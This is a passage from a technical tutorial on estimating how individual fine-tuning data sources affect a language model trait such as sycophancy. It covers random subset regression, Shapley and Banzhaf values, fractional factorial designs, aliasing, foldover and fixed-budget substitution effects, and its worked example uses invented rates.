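The last column follows from the variance of a coefficient, which is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)). A high fraction brings the estimate close to the leave-one-out effect of 20 points, but few runs then lack A, so the developer needs more runs in total. Three quarters seems a reasonable compromise for someone who plans to delete one or two sources from a finished recipe.

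Redundancy among sources is a reason to use a lower inclusion fraction. Suppose that any one of five sources is enough to produce a trait. Adding one of them changes the outcome only when the other four are absent, which happens in 41% of draws at an inclusion fraction of 0.2, 6% at 0.5, and 0.2% at 0.8. Ilyas and colleagues also find, for images, that low fractions are better when large groups of similar examples drive a prediction, and high fractions are better when it depends on a few.

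The developer usually doesn't know in advance which case applies. In one poisoning test by Lin and colleagues, removing up to half of the training data at random left the poisoned prediction unchanged, and it shifted only in subsets with 10% to 50% of the data. They therefore draw a new inclusion fraction p for each run from a grid of values. This makes the columns of the regression correlated, because a run with a high p tends to include most sources. To remove the correlation, they replace each source's indicator with a number proportional to 1/p when the source is present and −1/(1 − p) when it is absent.

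### What the linear fit leaves out

*Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly what a linear datamodel captures. Any outcome that depends on which sources are present is a sum of a constant, one term for each source, one for each pair, one for each group of three, and so on. At an inclusion fraction of one half, the terms are products of the +1 and −1 codes. The example's formula, rate = 20 + 8a + 4b + 2ab, is such a sum, with 124 of the 128 coefficients equal to zero.

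These terms are uncorrelated across random subsets, so the variance of the true rate is the sum of the squared coefficients, excluding the constant, which is 8² + 4² + 2² = 84. With enough runs, the linear fit recovers the single-source terms exactly, and its mean squared error is the sum of the squared coefficients of the higher-order terms. Here that is 2² = 4, so the linear fit explains 80/84, or 95%, of the variance.

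Real runs also contain noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 3 points, the mean squared error of the linear fit on new runs is about 4 + 9 = 13, with the 4 coming from interactions and the 9 from noise. Repeating some of the subsets with new seeds provides an estimate of the noise term, and subtracting it from the total error shows how much the interactions matter.

The developer should train more than once on only a few of the subsets, though. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) treats training noise and the error from using a finite number of subsets as separate problems, and describes averaging five or more retrainings per subset as common practice when researchers test attribution scores. This averaging wastes runs when the goal is to estimate main effects. In the example, training once on each of 60 subsets gives a standard error of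 about 1 point, while training five times on each of 12 subsets gives more than 2 points.

Saunshi and colleagues also estimate the size of the higher terms without fitting a datamodel. They train pairs of models on subsets that overlap by a chosen amount and measure how quickly the outcomes diverge as the overlap shrinks. The number of runs depends on the accuracy required, not on the number of training examples, so the method is useful with 50,000 images but hardly needed with seven sources. For almost half of the 1,000 test images they examined, the higher terms made up less than 10% of the total. However, their total includes the square of the constant, which lowers the share. In the sycophancy example, the share would be 4/484, or less than 1%, even though the interaction accounts for 5% of the variance.

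The linear fit was worst for images near the boundary between two classes. The choice of scale may be part of the reason. Saunshi and colleagues consider an outcome that switches on when more than half of a group of training examples are present. At inclusion fractions above one half, removing a large part of the group can have an effect exponentially larger than the sum of the individual effects. If the probability rises smoothly along a logistic curve, converting it to log-odds makes the effects add up exactly. A developer who finds a large leftover error should therefore refit the same runs in log-odds before concluding that the sources interact.

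Interactions are sometimes large. In *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026) built a reasoning task in which a model needs three kinds of fact to answer a question and several of the 24 training groups supply the same kind. They trained a small transformer from scratch on each subset. Going from 512 to 1,024 subsets lowered the normalized error of the linear datamodel only from 0.687 to 0.669, but with pairwise terms the error fell from 0.467 to 0.348. An error that hardly falls as runs are added suggests that the datamodel lacks the right terms.

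Their own model did much better, and its result fell from 0.188 to 0.071 in one version. It represents the outcome with a compact chain of small factors, one for each group. A related version uses a sum of a few products, each with one factor per group. A single product can represent an effect that requires three sources together, whereas a regression would need a separate three-way term.

The team designed that task to contain strong interactions, so it is weak evidence of how common they are. They also fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on subsets of examples about sports and music. The linear datamodel explained 58% of the variance in new subsets, the version with pairwise terms explained 57%, and the version with products explained 67%. With a few dozen runs, a linear fit is often a sensible start, even if it is incomplete.

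### Main effects and Shapley values

Game theorists call the main effect the Banzhaf value. It gives equal weight to every combination of the other sources. The better-known Shapley value uses different weights: it gives each possible number of other sources the same total weight, and then divides that weight equally among the subsets of that size. With seven sources, the weights are:

| Other sources present | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
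|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main effect (Banzhaf) | 1.6% | 9.4% | 23.4% | 31.3% | 23.4% | 9.4% | 1.6% |
| Shapley value | 14.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Leave-one-out | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Lin and colleagues prove that if the inclusion fraction p is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 for each run, the average marginal effect equals the Shapley value. In the example, the effect of A is 12 + 8p and the average p is one half, so the Shapley value of A is 16 points, the same as its main effect. The Shapley value and the main effect agree whenever no interaction involves more than two sources.

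Main effects and Shapley values differ when three sources act together. Suppose that C, D and E raise the rate by 12 points, but only if all three are present. Each has a main effect of 3 points, because the other two are both present in a quarter of the subsets. The main effects add up to 9 points, which leaves 3 of the 12 unassigned. Each Shapley value is 4 points, so together they account for all 12. Shapley values always add up to the difference in rate between the full set of sources and the empty set, so they suit a developer who wants to divide a trait completely among its sources.

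An estimate of a Shapley value is noisier than an estimate of a main effect because the Shapley value places a seventh of its weight on one comparison, between the full set and the full set without the source, and another seventh on the comparison between the source alone and no sources. If the developer trained once on each of the 128 subsets, with a run noise of 3 points, the standard error would be 0.5 points for a main effect, 1.0 for a Shapley value, and 4.2 for a leave-one-out effect.

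Wang and Jia (2022) prove in *Data Banzhaf* that among a broad family of such averages, which includes the Shapley value and leave-one-out, the Banzhaf value tolerates the most noise before any two data points swap ranks. They also calculated values for 20 CIFAR-10 images five times, changing only the training seed. The average correlation between repeated rankings was 0.04 for the Shapley value and 0.001 for leave-one-out, so the rankings were practically random. Single images have tiny effects, so rankings of whole sources should be much more stable.

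Computing Shapley values exactly for nine sources would normally take 511 training runs, one for each non-empty subset. In *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2026) needed only nine runs for the sources of UltraFeedback, a collection of preference data. They trained one model on each source and recorded how much the training changed the log-probability of each response in a fixed set. They added up these changes to predict the result of training on several sources. For DPO and similar methods, this sum is exact up to a constant for each prompt if the developer trains on the sources one after another and reaches the optimum each time.

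Real training stops short of the optimum, so they compared the sums with models they had trained on three, six and nine sources. The differences were at most twice those between two runs with different seeds. This is encouraging, but the comparison models also trained on the sources one after another, whereas developers usually mix them. The method can only score prepared responses, so a sycophancy test would have to offer fixed answers. It also assumes that changes in log-probability are additive, so it misses some interactions that a retraining experiment could detect.

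Heidari and colleagues ran a more direct check on a problem with eight training groups. They trained a simple classifier on all 256 subsets to calculate the exact values, then estimated the same values from a sample of the subsets. With 32 subsets, their more flexible model, which includes products, was about as accurate as ordinary regressions. With 64, a quarter of the total, it was clearly better, with the lowest average error for Shapley values and for interactions between two and three groups.

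### Running a subset and its complement

Paired sampling is a small change to the random draw that can keep two-source interactions from distorting the estimated main effects. After training on each random subset, the developer also trains on its complement, which contains all the sources that the subset left out.

The run on A, C and F has a true rate of 22%, and its complement, the run on B, D, E and G, has a rate of 14%. Switching to the complement changes a to −a and b to −b, but leaves the product ab the same. The interaction therefore cancels in half the difference between the two rates, (22 − 14)/2 = 4, which equals 8a + 4b with a = +1 and b = −1. The main effects cancel in the average, 18, which equals 20 + 2ab.

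Terms with an odd number of sources change sign between a subset and its complement, and terms with an even number do not. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) proves that with paired sampling the regression splits into two problems, one for the odd terms and one for the even terms. It also shows that Shapley values depend only on the odd terms. A linear fit to paired runs therefore gives the same Shapley values as a fit that includes every two-source interaction. Three-source interactions are still a problem because they change sign, as the main effects do.

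The second subset of each pair is not an independent draw. Fumagalli and colleagues warn that this can increase the variance and that paired sampling won't always do better than unpaired sampling. It did better on all the problems they compared, but those involved explaining a model's prediction from its input features, where thousands of evaluations take little compute and repeating one gives the same result. In the seven-source example, the two methods do equally well at around 30 runs. With 64 runs, pairing reduces the standard error of a main effect from about 1.0 to 0.8 points. With 20 runs, pairing increases it, because ten pairs are barely enough to separate the effects of seven sources.

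### Flexibility and chance correlations

Random subsampling requires few decisions in advance. The developer can fit main effects first and add the 21 pairwise products later if there are enough runs to estimate all 29 coefficients. No run depends on another's result, so the developer can do them all in parallel, and a crash loses only that run's data. If the estimates are too rough, the developer can add more runs at any time. Stopping as soon as an effect becomes significant would produce extra false positives, so it is safer to stop when the standard errors are small enough.

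The main weakness is that with few runs, the columns of the regression are correlated by chance. Two sources should match, meaning both present or both absent, in about half the runs. With 16 runs, any given pair has an 8% chance of matching in at least 12 or at most four. Seven sources form 21 pairs, so the chance that at least one pair does this is about 80%.

Suppose A and C are each present in eight of the 16 runs, and in 12 runs they are either both present or both absent. A is then present in six of the eight runs with C and in two of the eight without it. A simple comparison of averages would make C appear to raise sycophancy by 8 points, even though it has no effect. The regression corrects for this, but the correction makes the estimates less precise.

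| Runs | Typical correlation between two sources | Standard error of a main effect |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 32 | 0.18 | 1.5 |
| 64 | 0.13 | 1.0 |
| 128 | 0.09 | 0.7 |

The regression also can't correct for terms it doesn't contain. If C's column happened to match the product ab in 12 of the 16 runs, a linear fit would attribute to C about 2 points that come from the interaction of A and B. Training on all 128 subsets once would remove these chance correlations and lower the standard error to 0.5 points. A developer who knows the number of runs in advance can eliminate correlations between sources with far fewer runs by choosing the subsets deliberately.

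## Factorial designs and the interactions they cannot separate

In a full two-level factorial, the developer trains once on every combination of present and absent sources. For three sources, A, B and C, that takes eight runs. The developer estimates A's main effect as the average rate in the four runs with A minus the average rate in the four runs without it. Each group includes B in two runs and C in two runs, so the main effects of B and C cancel. Regrouping the same eight runs by B or by C gives their main effects.

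The same runs can be used to estimate interactions. A and B match (both present or both absent) in four runs and differ in the other four. The average rate is (10 + 34)/2 = 22% when they match and (22 + 14)/2 = 18% when they differ. The interaction of A and B is the difference between these averages, 4 points.

Every estimate is therefore the difference between two averages of N/2 runs each, and all N runs contribute to every estimate. If the run noise is σ, the standard error is 2σ/√N. *The 2k-p Fractional Factorial Designs Part I* (Box and Hunter, 1961) gives the equivalent variance, 4σ²/N. For eight runs and σ = 3, the standard error is 2.1 points. Leave-one-out with eight runs has a standard error of √2 × 3 = 4.2 points, because each effect is the difference between two single runs. Leave-one-out needs 32 runs to reach 2.1 points, or 27 if the developer trains the shared baseline six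 times and each of the other sets three times.

Box and Hunter call the wealth of estimates from a large full factorial "almost an embarrassment". In a fractional factorial, the developer trains on only a chosen fraction of the 128 subsets and gives up estimates of most interactions among three or more sources. This also sacrifices some estimates the developer may care about.

### Seven sources in eight runs

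Write each run of the A, B, C factorial as a row of +1 and −1 codes. Multiplying the A and B columns gives a fourth column, AB, which is +1 when the two match. AC, BC and ABC work the same way. These seven columns are all balanced, and any two of them are uncorrelated. If interactions are negligible, the four product columns have nothing to measure, so the developer can use them to decide when to include D, E, F and G:

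D = AB, E = AC, F = BC, G = ABC

These four rules are the design's generators. Under the first, a run includes mathematics data whenever A and B match. *Tables of 2k-p Fractional Factorial Designs*, a textbook appendix, lists the same generators for seven factors in eight runs.

| Run | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | Sources in the run | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | − | − | − | + | + | + | − | D, E, F | 10% |
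| 2 | + | − | − | − | − | + | + | A, F, G | 22% |
| 3 | − | + | − | − | + | − | + | B, E, G | 14% |
| 4 | + | + | − | + | − | − | − | A, B, D | 34% |
| 5 | − | − | + | + | − | − | + | C, D, G | 10% |
| 6 | + | − | + | − | + | − | − | A, C, E | 22% |
| 7 | − | + | + | − | − | + | − | B, C, F | 14% |
| 8 | + | + | + | + | + | + | + | All seven | 34% |

Each source is included in four runs and left out of the other four. For any two sources, each of the four combinations occurs in two runs. Run 8 is the full recipe, which the developer probably wants to train anyway.

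Ignoring noise, the estimates are correct for A (28 − 12 = 16 points), B (24 − 16 = 8 points), and C, E, F and G (all zero). But the four runs with D average (10 + 34 + 10 + 34)/4 = 22% and the four without it average 18%, so mathematics data appears to raise sycophancy by 4 points, although it has no effect. The 4 points are the interaction of the two chat sources, because D is present exactly when A and B are both present or both absent.

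Repeating the design would make this worse. After one pass through the eight runs, 4 points is about two standard errors, and a careful developer might ignore it. After ten passes, the standard error is 0.7 points, and the evidence for the false effect looks overwhelming.

The design also uses eight runs to estimate eight quantities (the average and seven effects), so no run is left for measuring the noise. The developer has to estimate the noise from repeated runs or infer it from the effects that appear to be zero.

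### Finding the aliases

A little algebra gives every case of this kind. A column multiplied by itself is all +1, written I. Multiplying both sides of D = AB by D therefore gives I = ABD, and the other generators give I = ACE, I = BCF and I = ABCG. The product of any of these "words" also equals I, because repeated letters cancel. For example, ABD × ACE = BCDE. Lecture notes from Purdue University give the general recipe, which is to multiply the generators' words two at a time, then three at a time, and so on. The result is the defining relation:

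I = ABD = ACE = AFG = BCF = BEG = CDG = DEF
= ABCG = ABEF = ACDF = ADEG = BCDE = BDFG = CEFG
= ABCDEFG

Multiplying each term in the defining relation by D gives the effects aliased with D. ABD becomes AB, CDG becomes CG and DEF becomes EF. Repeating this for each source gives the alias table, which here omits interactions among three or more sources.

| Main effect | Two-source interactions in the same column |
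|---|---|
| A | BD, CE, FG |
| B | AD, CF, EG |
| C | AE, BF, DG |
| D | AB, CG, EF |
| E | AC, BG, DF |
| F | AG, BC, DE |
| G | AF, BE, CD |

All 21 pairs are in the table, so every pair that interacts will distort some main effect. The estimate in each column is the sum of everything aliased there. In the D column it is D + AB + CG + EF, or 0 + 4 + 0 + 0. NIST's *Confounding (also called aliasing)*, a page in the US standards agency's engineering statistics handbook, notes that such a sum is a good estimate of the main effect if the interactions in it are small, which is the sparsity assumption introduced at the start. In the example only one of the 21 pairs interacts, which is about as sparse as a developer could hope for, but the estimate for D is still 4 when its true main effect is 0.

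The developer can control which column an expected interaction falls in by choosing which source gets which letter. If the interaction of A and B is the main worry, it may be better to put it in a column with no main effect. Merging the code and mathematics data into one source, C, leaves six sources and frees the D column, which then estimates AB + CG + EF. The only drawback is that the experiment can no longer separate the effect of code from that of mathematics.

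### The mirror-image runs

The generator could just as well have been D = −AB, with mathematics data present when exactly one of A and B is. The D column would then estimate D − AB − CG − EF, and mathematics data would appear to lower sycophancy by 4 points. Neither design alone isolates the effect of mathematics data, but averaging their two estimates would, because the two-factor interactions cancel.

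Foldover applies the idea to all the sources at once. For each of the eight runs, the developer does another training run with every sign reversed.

| Run | Mirror of | Sources in the run | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | A, B, C, G | 34% |
| 10 | 2 | B, C, D, E | 14% |
| 11 | 3 | A, C, D, F | 22% |
| 12 | 4 | C, E, F, G | 10% |
| 13 | 5 | A, B, E, F | 34% |
| 14 | 6 | B, D, F, G | 14% |
| 15 | 7 | A, D, E, G | 22% |
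| 16 | 8 | None | 10% |

In these eight runs the average is 18% with D and 22% without it, so the estimated effect is −4 points. Averaging this with the +4 from the first eight runs gives zero, D's true main effect. Half the difference between the two estimates is 4 points, which is AB + CG + EF. The same cancellation occurs in paired sampling. *Foldover Plans for Factorial Designs* (2003) describes reversing all the signs as a common follow-up to designs like the eight-run one. *Powerful Foldover Designs* (Stallrich, Singh and colleagues, 2025) notes that many later designs include foldover because of this cancellation.

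All seven main effects are now free of two-source interactions, and their standard error has fallen to 1.5 points. Run 16 requires no training because it is the starting checkpoint. But if that checkpoint is a base model that doesn't answer like an assistant, its trait rate may not be comparable with those of the other runs.

It also doesn't matter much if the developer trains the second eight runs a month later. Suppose a new version of the judge scores everything 2 points higher. Each source is present in half of the runs in each batch, so the shift cancels out of every main effect and out of the two-source estimates.

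The words with an even number of letters still equal I in the combined design, so ABCG, ABEF and CEFG alias AB, CG and EF with one another. All 21 pairs fall into seven such groups of three. The main effects are also still aliased with interactions among three sources. For example, BCDE aliases B with CDE. If code, mathematics and refusal data raised the rate by 12 points, but only when all three were present, general chat would look 3 points more harmful than it is.

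### Splitting AB from CG and EF

After 16 runs, the developer knows that A and B matter individually, that the other five sources don't seem to, and that one of three interactions has an effect of about 4 points. The best guess is AB, because sources that interact usually have visible main effects too, and it would be odd for code and long documents to matter only as a pair. If A and B are the only active sources, the 16 runs contain each of their four combinations four times, so no more runs are needed to estimate their interaction. But a developer who is about to redesign the chat data might want to confirm that guess first.

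Another full foldover would only repeat the 16 runs, which already contain their own mirror images. Stat-Ease's *Foldover*, from the documentation of a program for designing experiments, warns that a full foldover separates no additional effects in a design that already separates main effects from two-source interactions. The recommended follow-up is to reverse a single source. Reversing only A, for example, changes the sign of AB but not of CG or EF.

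Doing this for all 16 runs would double the experiment, but half of them are enough. NIST describes the same saving for a smaller design, where four extra runs do the job of eight. In the example, a good choice is to take the eight runs without D and reverse A in each:

| AB matches | AB differs |
|---|---|
| F, G (10%) | B, C, G (14%) |
| C, E (10%) | B, E, F (14%) |
| A, B, E, G (34%) | A (22%) |
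| A, B, C, F (34%) | A, C, E, F, G (22%) |

D is in none of these runs, and every other source is in two on the left and two on the right, so the main effects cancel. The left column averages 22% and the right column 18%, a difference of +4 percentage points. If the interaction had been CG or EF, the difference would have been −4 points, because in these runs C and G match, and E and F match, only when A and B differ.

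| Eight extra runs | Expected result if AB is responsible | Expected result if CG or EF is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat any of the earlier blocks of eight | +4 | +4 |
| Every combination of A and B, twice, without the other sources | +4 | 0 |
| Reverse A in the eight runs without D | +4 | −4 |

The standard error of each result is 2.1 points. Reversing A separates the two explanations by 8 points, nearly four standard errors, whereas the more obvious experiment with A and B alone separates them by only 4 points. If the result had been −4, the developer could have reversed C in the same way to tell CG from EF.

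### Resolution

Box and Hunter summarize a design's aliasing with a Roman numeral, its resolution. It equals the number of letters in the shortest word of the defining relation. In a design of resolution R, an effect of p sources is never aliased with an effect of fewer than R − p sources. In practice three levels matter:

- Resolution III: main effects are clear of each other but aliased with two-source interactions. The eight-run design is an example, because its shortest words have three letters.
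- Resolution IV: main effects are clear of two-source interactions, but these are aliased with each other. The 16-run design is an example.
- Resolution V: main effects and two-source interactions are all clear of each other, and two-source interactions are aliased only with interactions among three or more.

The number of runs depends strongly on which of these the developer wants. The table gives the smallest regular fraction. A regular fraction is built from generators, and its run count is always a power of two.

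| Sources | Resolution III | Resolution IV | Resolution V | Full factorial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| 7 | 8 | 16 | 64 | 128 |
| 11 | 16 | 32 | 128 | 2,048 |
| 15 | 16 | 32 | 256 | 32,768 |

(Plackett–Burman designs fill some of the gaps between powers of two.)

With five sources, 16 runs are enough to estimate all five main effects and all ten pairwise interactions. With seven sources, going from resolution IV to resolution V takes 48 more runs, which is a lot for estimating pairwise interactions that are mostly zero.

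A useful compromise uses 32 runs, with A to E forming a full factorial, F = ABCD and G = ABDE. The defining relation is I = ABCDF = ABDEG = CEFG, so the resolution is still only IV. But the only pairs aliased with each other are the six among C, E, F and G. The other 15, including every pair that involves A, B or D, are clear. A developer who suspects three factors in particular should assign them to A, B and D. Box and Hunter recommend fractions for cases like this, where a few "major" variables may interact and a larger number of "minor" ones probably have only main effects.

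Resolution also matters when most sources turn out to be inert, because any R − 1 sources in a design of resolution R form a complete factorial by themselves. Box and Hunter note that 32 runs are enough to give a complete factorial in any three of 16 variables. The developer doesn't have to know in advance which three matter, but the other 13 must have no effect. An interaction among those 13 would still show up in another estimate.

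How much an alias matters depends on the size of the interactions in the data. In an example with four variables, Box and Hunter split the full factorial into two halves of eight runs each. One half gives main effects of 5.4, −0.4, 7.6 and 0.8, and the other gives 5.8, −0.2, 7.8 and −1.0. Either half alone would have led to the conclusion that the first and third variables matter. If a three-variable interaction had been larger, the halves would have disagreed.

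### Regular fractions and random subsets

With the same number of runs, a regular fraction estimates main effects more precisely than random subsets do. Chance correlations between random columns inflate the variance of each coefficient by a factor of about N/(N − k − 2) for N runs and k sources. The formula is exact for columns drawn from a normal distribution and a reasonable approximation for columns set by coin flips. For seven sources, the factor is 2.3 at 16 runs and 1.2 at 64.

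The formula also means that random sampling wastes about k + 2 runs, however many the developer does. With seven sources, that is nine runs, which is more than half of a 16-run experiment but only about 7% of a 128-run one.

| Runs | One source at a time | Random subsets | Orthogonal design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.2 | No usable estimate | 2.1 |
| 16 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 32 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
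| 64 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 128 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

These are standard errors in percentage points for the seven-source example. The figures for random subsets also include some scatter from the interaction of A and B, which the linear regression treats as noise. The first column is for the leave-one-out effect, not the main effect.

The two kinds of design also differ in which estimates an interaction affects. In the eight-run fraction, all 4 points of the AB interaction go into the estimate for D, and the other six estimates don't change. In 16 random runs, AB has a typical correlation of 0.25 with each source's column, so it shifts all seven estimates by about a point each, some up and some down. A random design is safer if the developer will act on any single estimate that looks large, because it spreads the error across the estimates. A regular fraction concentrates the error in estimates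 that the developer can identify before training anything.

With fewer than about four or five runs per source, the regular fraction seems to me clearly more precise. But it has to be at least resolution IV unless the developer has good reason to rule out interactions or is prepared to fold the design over afterwards.

 

Random subsets are better when the number of runs is uncertain or some runs may crash. In the eight-run fraction, losing one run leaves seven results for estimating eight unknowns. Random subsets also suit a developer who can do several dozen runs and expects many small interactions, because repeating the 16-run fraction would never separate them.

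### Choosing the aliases so that they can be decoded

A regular fraction adds up the effects in each alias group, and reversing chosen sources changes the signs within the sum. The follow-up to the 16-run design used one such reversal. With several, the pattern of sign changes identifies the responsible effect. For the group that contains D, it works like this:

| Block of eight runs | D | AB | CG | EF |
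|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | + | + | + | + |
| All sources reversed | − | + | + | + |
| Only A reversed | + | − | + | + |
| Only C reversed | + | + | − | + |

If exactly one of the four effects is real, the signs of the four estimates show which one. In the example, the estimates are +4, +4, −4 and +4, and their signs match only AB.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) turns this into an algorithm for hundreds of factors. The factors are parts of a prompt, such as words or documents, rather than data sources. For each observation, the algorithm masks some of the parts and records the model's output. In the review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", for example, "never" and "fails" interact, because each is negative separately but they are positive together.

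SPEX chooses the masks so that the possible effects fall at random into 256 alias groups. If only a few effects are large, most groups contain at most one of them. The algorithm then repeats the masks with chosen sets of inputs reversed. It takes these sets from an error-correcting code, like those that protect messages sent over noisy channels, so it can identify the effect even if some of the signs are wrong. It repeats this process with three independent groupings and subtracts each identified effect from the other groupings to reveal more effects.

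The method handles about 1,000 inputs, and Kang and colleagues report that it reconstructs the model's outputs up to 20% better than methods that ignore interactions. But with their settings, the number of observations is about 3,840 times the logarithm of the number of inputs, or tens of thousands for 1,000 inputs. That many observations are feasible when each is one pass through a model, but not when each is a training run. Retraining experiments can still apply the principle of choosing reversals that give each suspected interaction a different pattern of signs.

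*CUBE* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) stays closer to the classical designs. It assigns factors to the columns of a regular fraction at random, gives each a random sign, and adds the mirror image of every run. With seven factors and 16 runs, this is the folded design for the seven sources with the letters shuffled. The shuffling makes the estimates right on average over all possible assignments. It also lets the experimenter calculate the exact probability that two pairs with no factor in common are aliased. With N runs this is 1/(N/2 − 3), which is one in five for 16 runs and one in 29 for 64.

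The same average error can come from many small errors or a few large ones, as one of their simulations shows. It used 64 runs to estimate an interaction with a coefficient of 0.8, in the presence of either one other interaction with a coefficient of 1 or 45 small interactions with the same total strength. The mean squared error was the same in both cases, but only the single large interaction ever gave the estimate the wrong sign. That happened in one design out of 58, and the estimate was usually perfect otherwise, whereas the 45 small interactions usually made it a little off. A developer trains with only one assignment of letters, so a single strong unexpected interaction is the case to worry about.

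Kim and colleagues also compared CUBE with other methods on models of house prices, wine quality and income, where the factors were 8 to 14 input features. A regression on all main effects and pairs did poorly with few observations but had the lowest average error at the largest numbers of observations, between 128 and 1,024. This fits the advice to use a fractional design when runs are scarce and a joint regression when they are not. But none of these comparisons includes anything like run noise.

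### Factorials in machine learning

*Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a resolution IV fraction to study an AI agent that writes input files for a geophysics simulator. The experiment trained no models, and its factors were four additions to the agent rather than data sources: document retrieval (R), a check that stops it from finishing with an invalid file (S), a validator it can call while working (X), and a page of notes in its prompt (M). Ho and colleagues rejected the usual one-at-a-time ablation because it can't detect two components that help only in combination. They ran eight of the 16 combinations three times each, setting the fourth factor equal to the product of the other three.

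Retrieval had the largest main effect, lowering the average score by 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other three main effects were between −0.008 and +0.011. The spread between repeats implies a standard error of about 0.009, so only the effect of retrieval is clearly larger than the noise. The eight averages also give an estimate of −0.010 for the interaction of R and S. This interaction is aliased with that of X and M, but the estimate is too close to zero for the two to be worth separating.

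As a check, the team also ran S, X and M together, a combination missing from the fraction. The main effects predict a score of 0.923, and the measured score was 0.911, a difference well within the noise for three runs. Testing one new combination like this is a simple way to see whether a fraction has missed an important effect.

Ho and colleagues also mention that S and X use the same checking program, so their effects partly overlap. Data sources can overlap too. If two chat datasets share many conversations, adding the second changes little once the first is present, which produces an interaction that has nothing to do with how the model learns.

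A follow-up on a molecular dynamics simulator used an unbalanced design of six combinations, in which only the bare agent, with nothing switched on, lacked M (the notes). For the DeepSeek model, the notes appeared to add 2.13 points on a ten-point scale, the largest effect. This figure compares the bare agent with the average of the other five combinations, so it also includes whatever R, S and X contributed. Similarly, the reported effect of R includes part of whatever M contributed. It is 1.55 points as reported, but 1.06 among the five combinations that include M.

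Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, ran a factorial experiment that did involve retraining. They inserted extra text while training Pythia-14M, a very small language model, and varied the type of text, the amount (four levels from 12,500 to 100,000 samples), and whether it was inserted all at once or spread out. The text was either natural samples that an attribution score had ranked highly, synthetic samples imitating their patterns, or random samples. They ran all 24 combinations and a baseline, for 25 runs in total. Of the three factors, only the type of text comes close to being a data source. They also measured the strength of the model's induction heads rather than a trait of its behaviour. Induction heads are internal components that continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed it before.

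The factors interacted strongly. Up to 50,000 samples, the synthetic text strengthened the induction heads more than the natural text did, but at 100,000 the natural text strengthened them more. Chen and colleagues suggest that the synthetic text had run out of variety. Spreading out the natural text always worked better than inserting it all at once, but spreading out the synthetic text worked better only for the smaller amounts. An experimenter who compared the two types at 12,500 samples and then scaled up the better one to 100,000 would have chosen the wrong type. With only one run per combination, the exact crossing point is uncertain, but an experiment that varied one factor at a time could not have found the crossing at all.

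## Designs when the total amount of training data is fixed

In the designs so far, each source is either included or left out, and leaving one out makes the training run shorter. Developers more often fix the total amount of training data because their compute is limited, so removing one source means using more data from the others. The effect of a source can then be defined only relative to the data that replaces it.

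### What takes the source's place

This example uses three of the seven sources: A (preference-style chat), B (general chat) and C (code). Every run trains on the same total number of examples, split equally among the sources it includes. The rates below are again invented, and the model's sycophancy rate before this training is 10%.

| Sources in the run | Share of each | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|---|
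| A | 100% | 40% |
| B | 100% | 20% |
| C | 100% | 10% |
| A, B | 50% | 36% |
| A, C | 50% | 25% |
| B, C | 50% | 15% |
| A, B, C | 33% | 26% |

Training on code doesn't increase sycophancy here, since a model trained only on code stays at 10%. But dropping code from the three-source run raises the rate from 26% to 36%, because chat data replaces it to keep the total fixed. In a leave-one-out experiment, code would therefore appear to protect against sycophancy.

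The effect of removing B isn't even a single number. It depends on how the developer uses the space that B leaves.

| What replaces B | Shares afterwards | Rate | Change from 26% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only C | A 33%, C 67% | 20% | −6 |
| A and C equally | A 50%, C 50% | 25% | −1 |
| Only A | A 67%, C 33% | 30% | +4 |

Each of these changes is a substitution effect, the change in the rate when data from one source replaces data from another. When the total amount of data is fixed, an experiment can measure only substitution effects.

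Letting the total shrink avoids substitution, but it confounds the effect of a source's content with the effect of training length. Suppose that every 1,000 fine-tuning examples, on any subject, raised the sycophancy rate by 1 point. A source with 2,000 examples would then seem to add 2 points and one with 10,000 would seem to add 10, so the largest sources would look the most harmful even if their content made no difference.

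A compromise is to fill every gap with the same neutral data. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), for example, varied the share of safety examples in the fine-tuning data from 0% to 60% and adjusted the number of general instruction examples to keep the total constant. The sources can then be compared because each one's effect is measured against the same filler. But if the filler itself increases sycophancy, every source that replaces it will look better than it is.

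The experiment should match the change the developer plans to make. If they plan to delete a source and scale up the rest, the experiment should do the same, but if they plan to delete it and train for less time, the experiment should let the total shrink.

### An experiment with eight task types

*A helps B while B hurts A*, by Siboni and Rostami, is a thorough example of a fixed-budget experiment, with 751 fine-tuning runs. It measures task accuracy, so its findings about particular data sources are weak evidence about traits such as sycophancy, but a study of traits would have the same design and pitfalls.

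Siboni and Rostami used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to turn passages from 110 papers on motor control into eight types of exercise: fill-in-the-blank items, two kinds of multiple choice, term matching, definitions, causal explanations, multi-hop questions (which need two pieces of evidence) and critiques of research methods. The training examples came from the 88 oldest papers and the test items from the 22 newest. Because all eight types came from the same papers, they differed mainly in the task given to the model.

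Each run used 6,000 examples divided equally among its sources, so a run on six sources had 1,000 examples from each. The sources never included the type of task used to test the model. In this respect, the tested task resembles a trait like sycophancy, which developers rarely teach with a dataset of its own.

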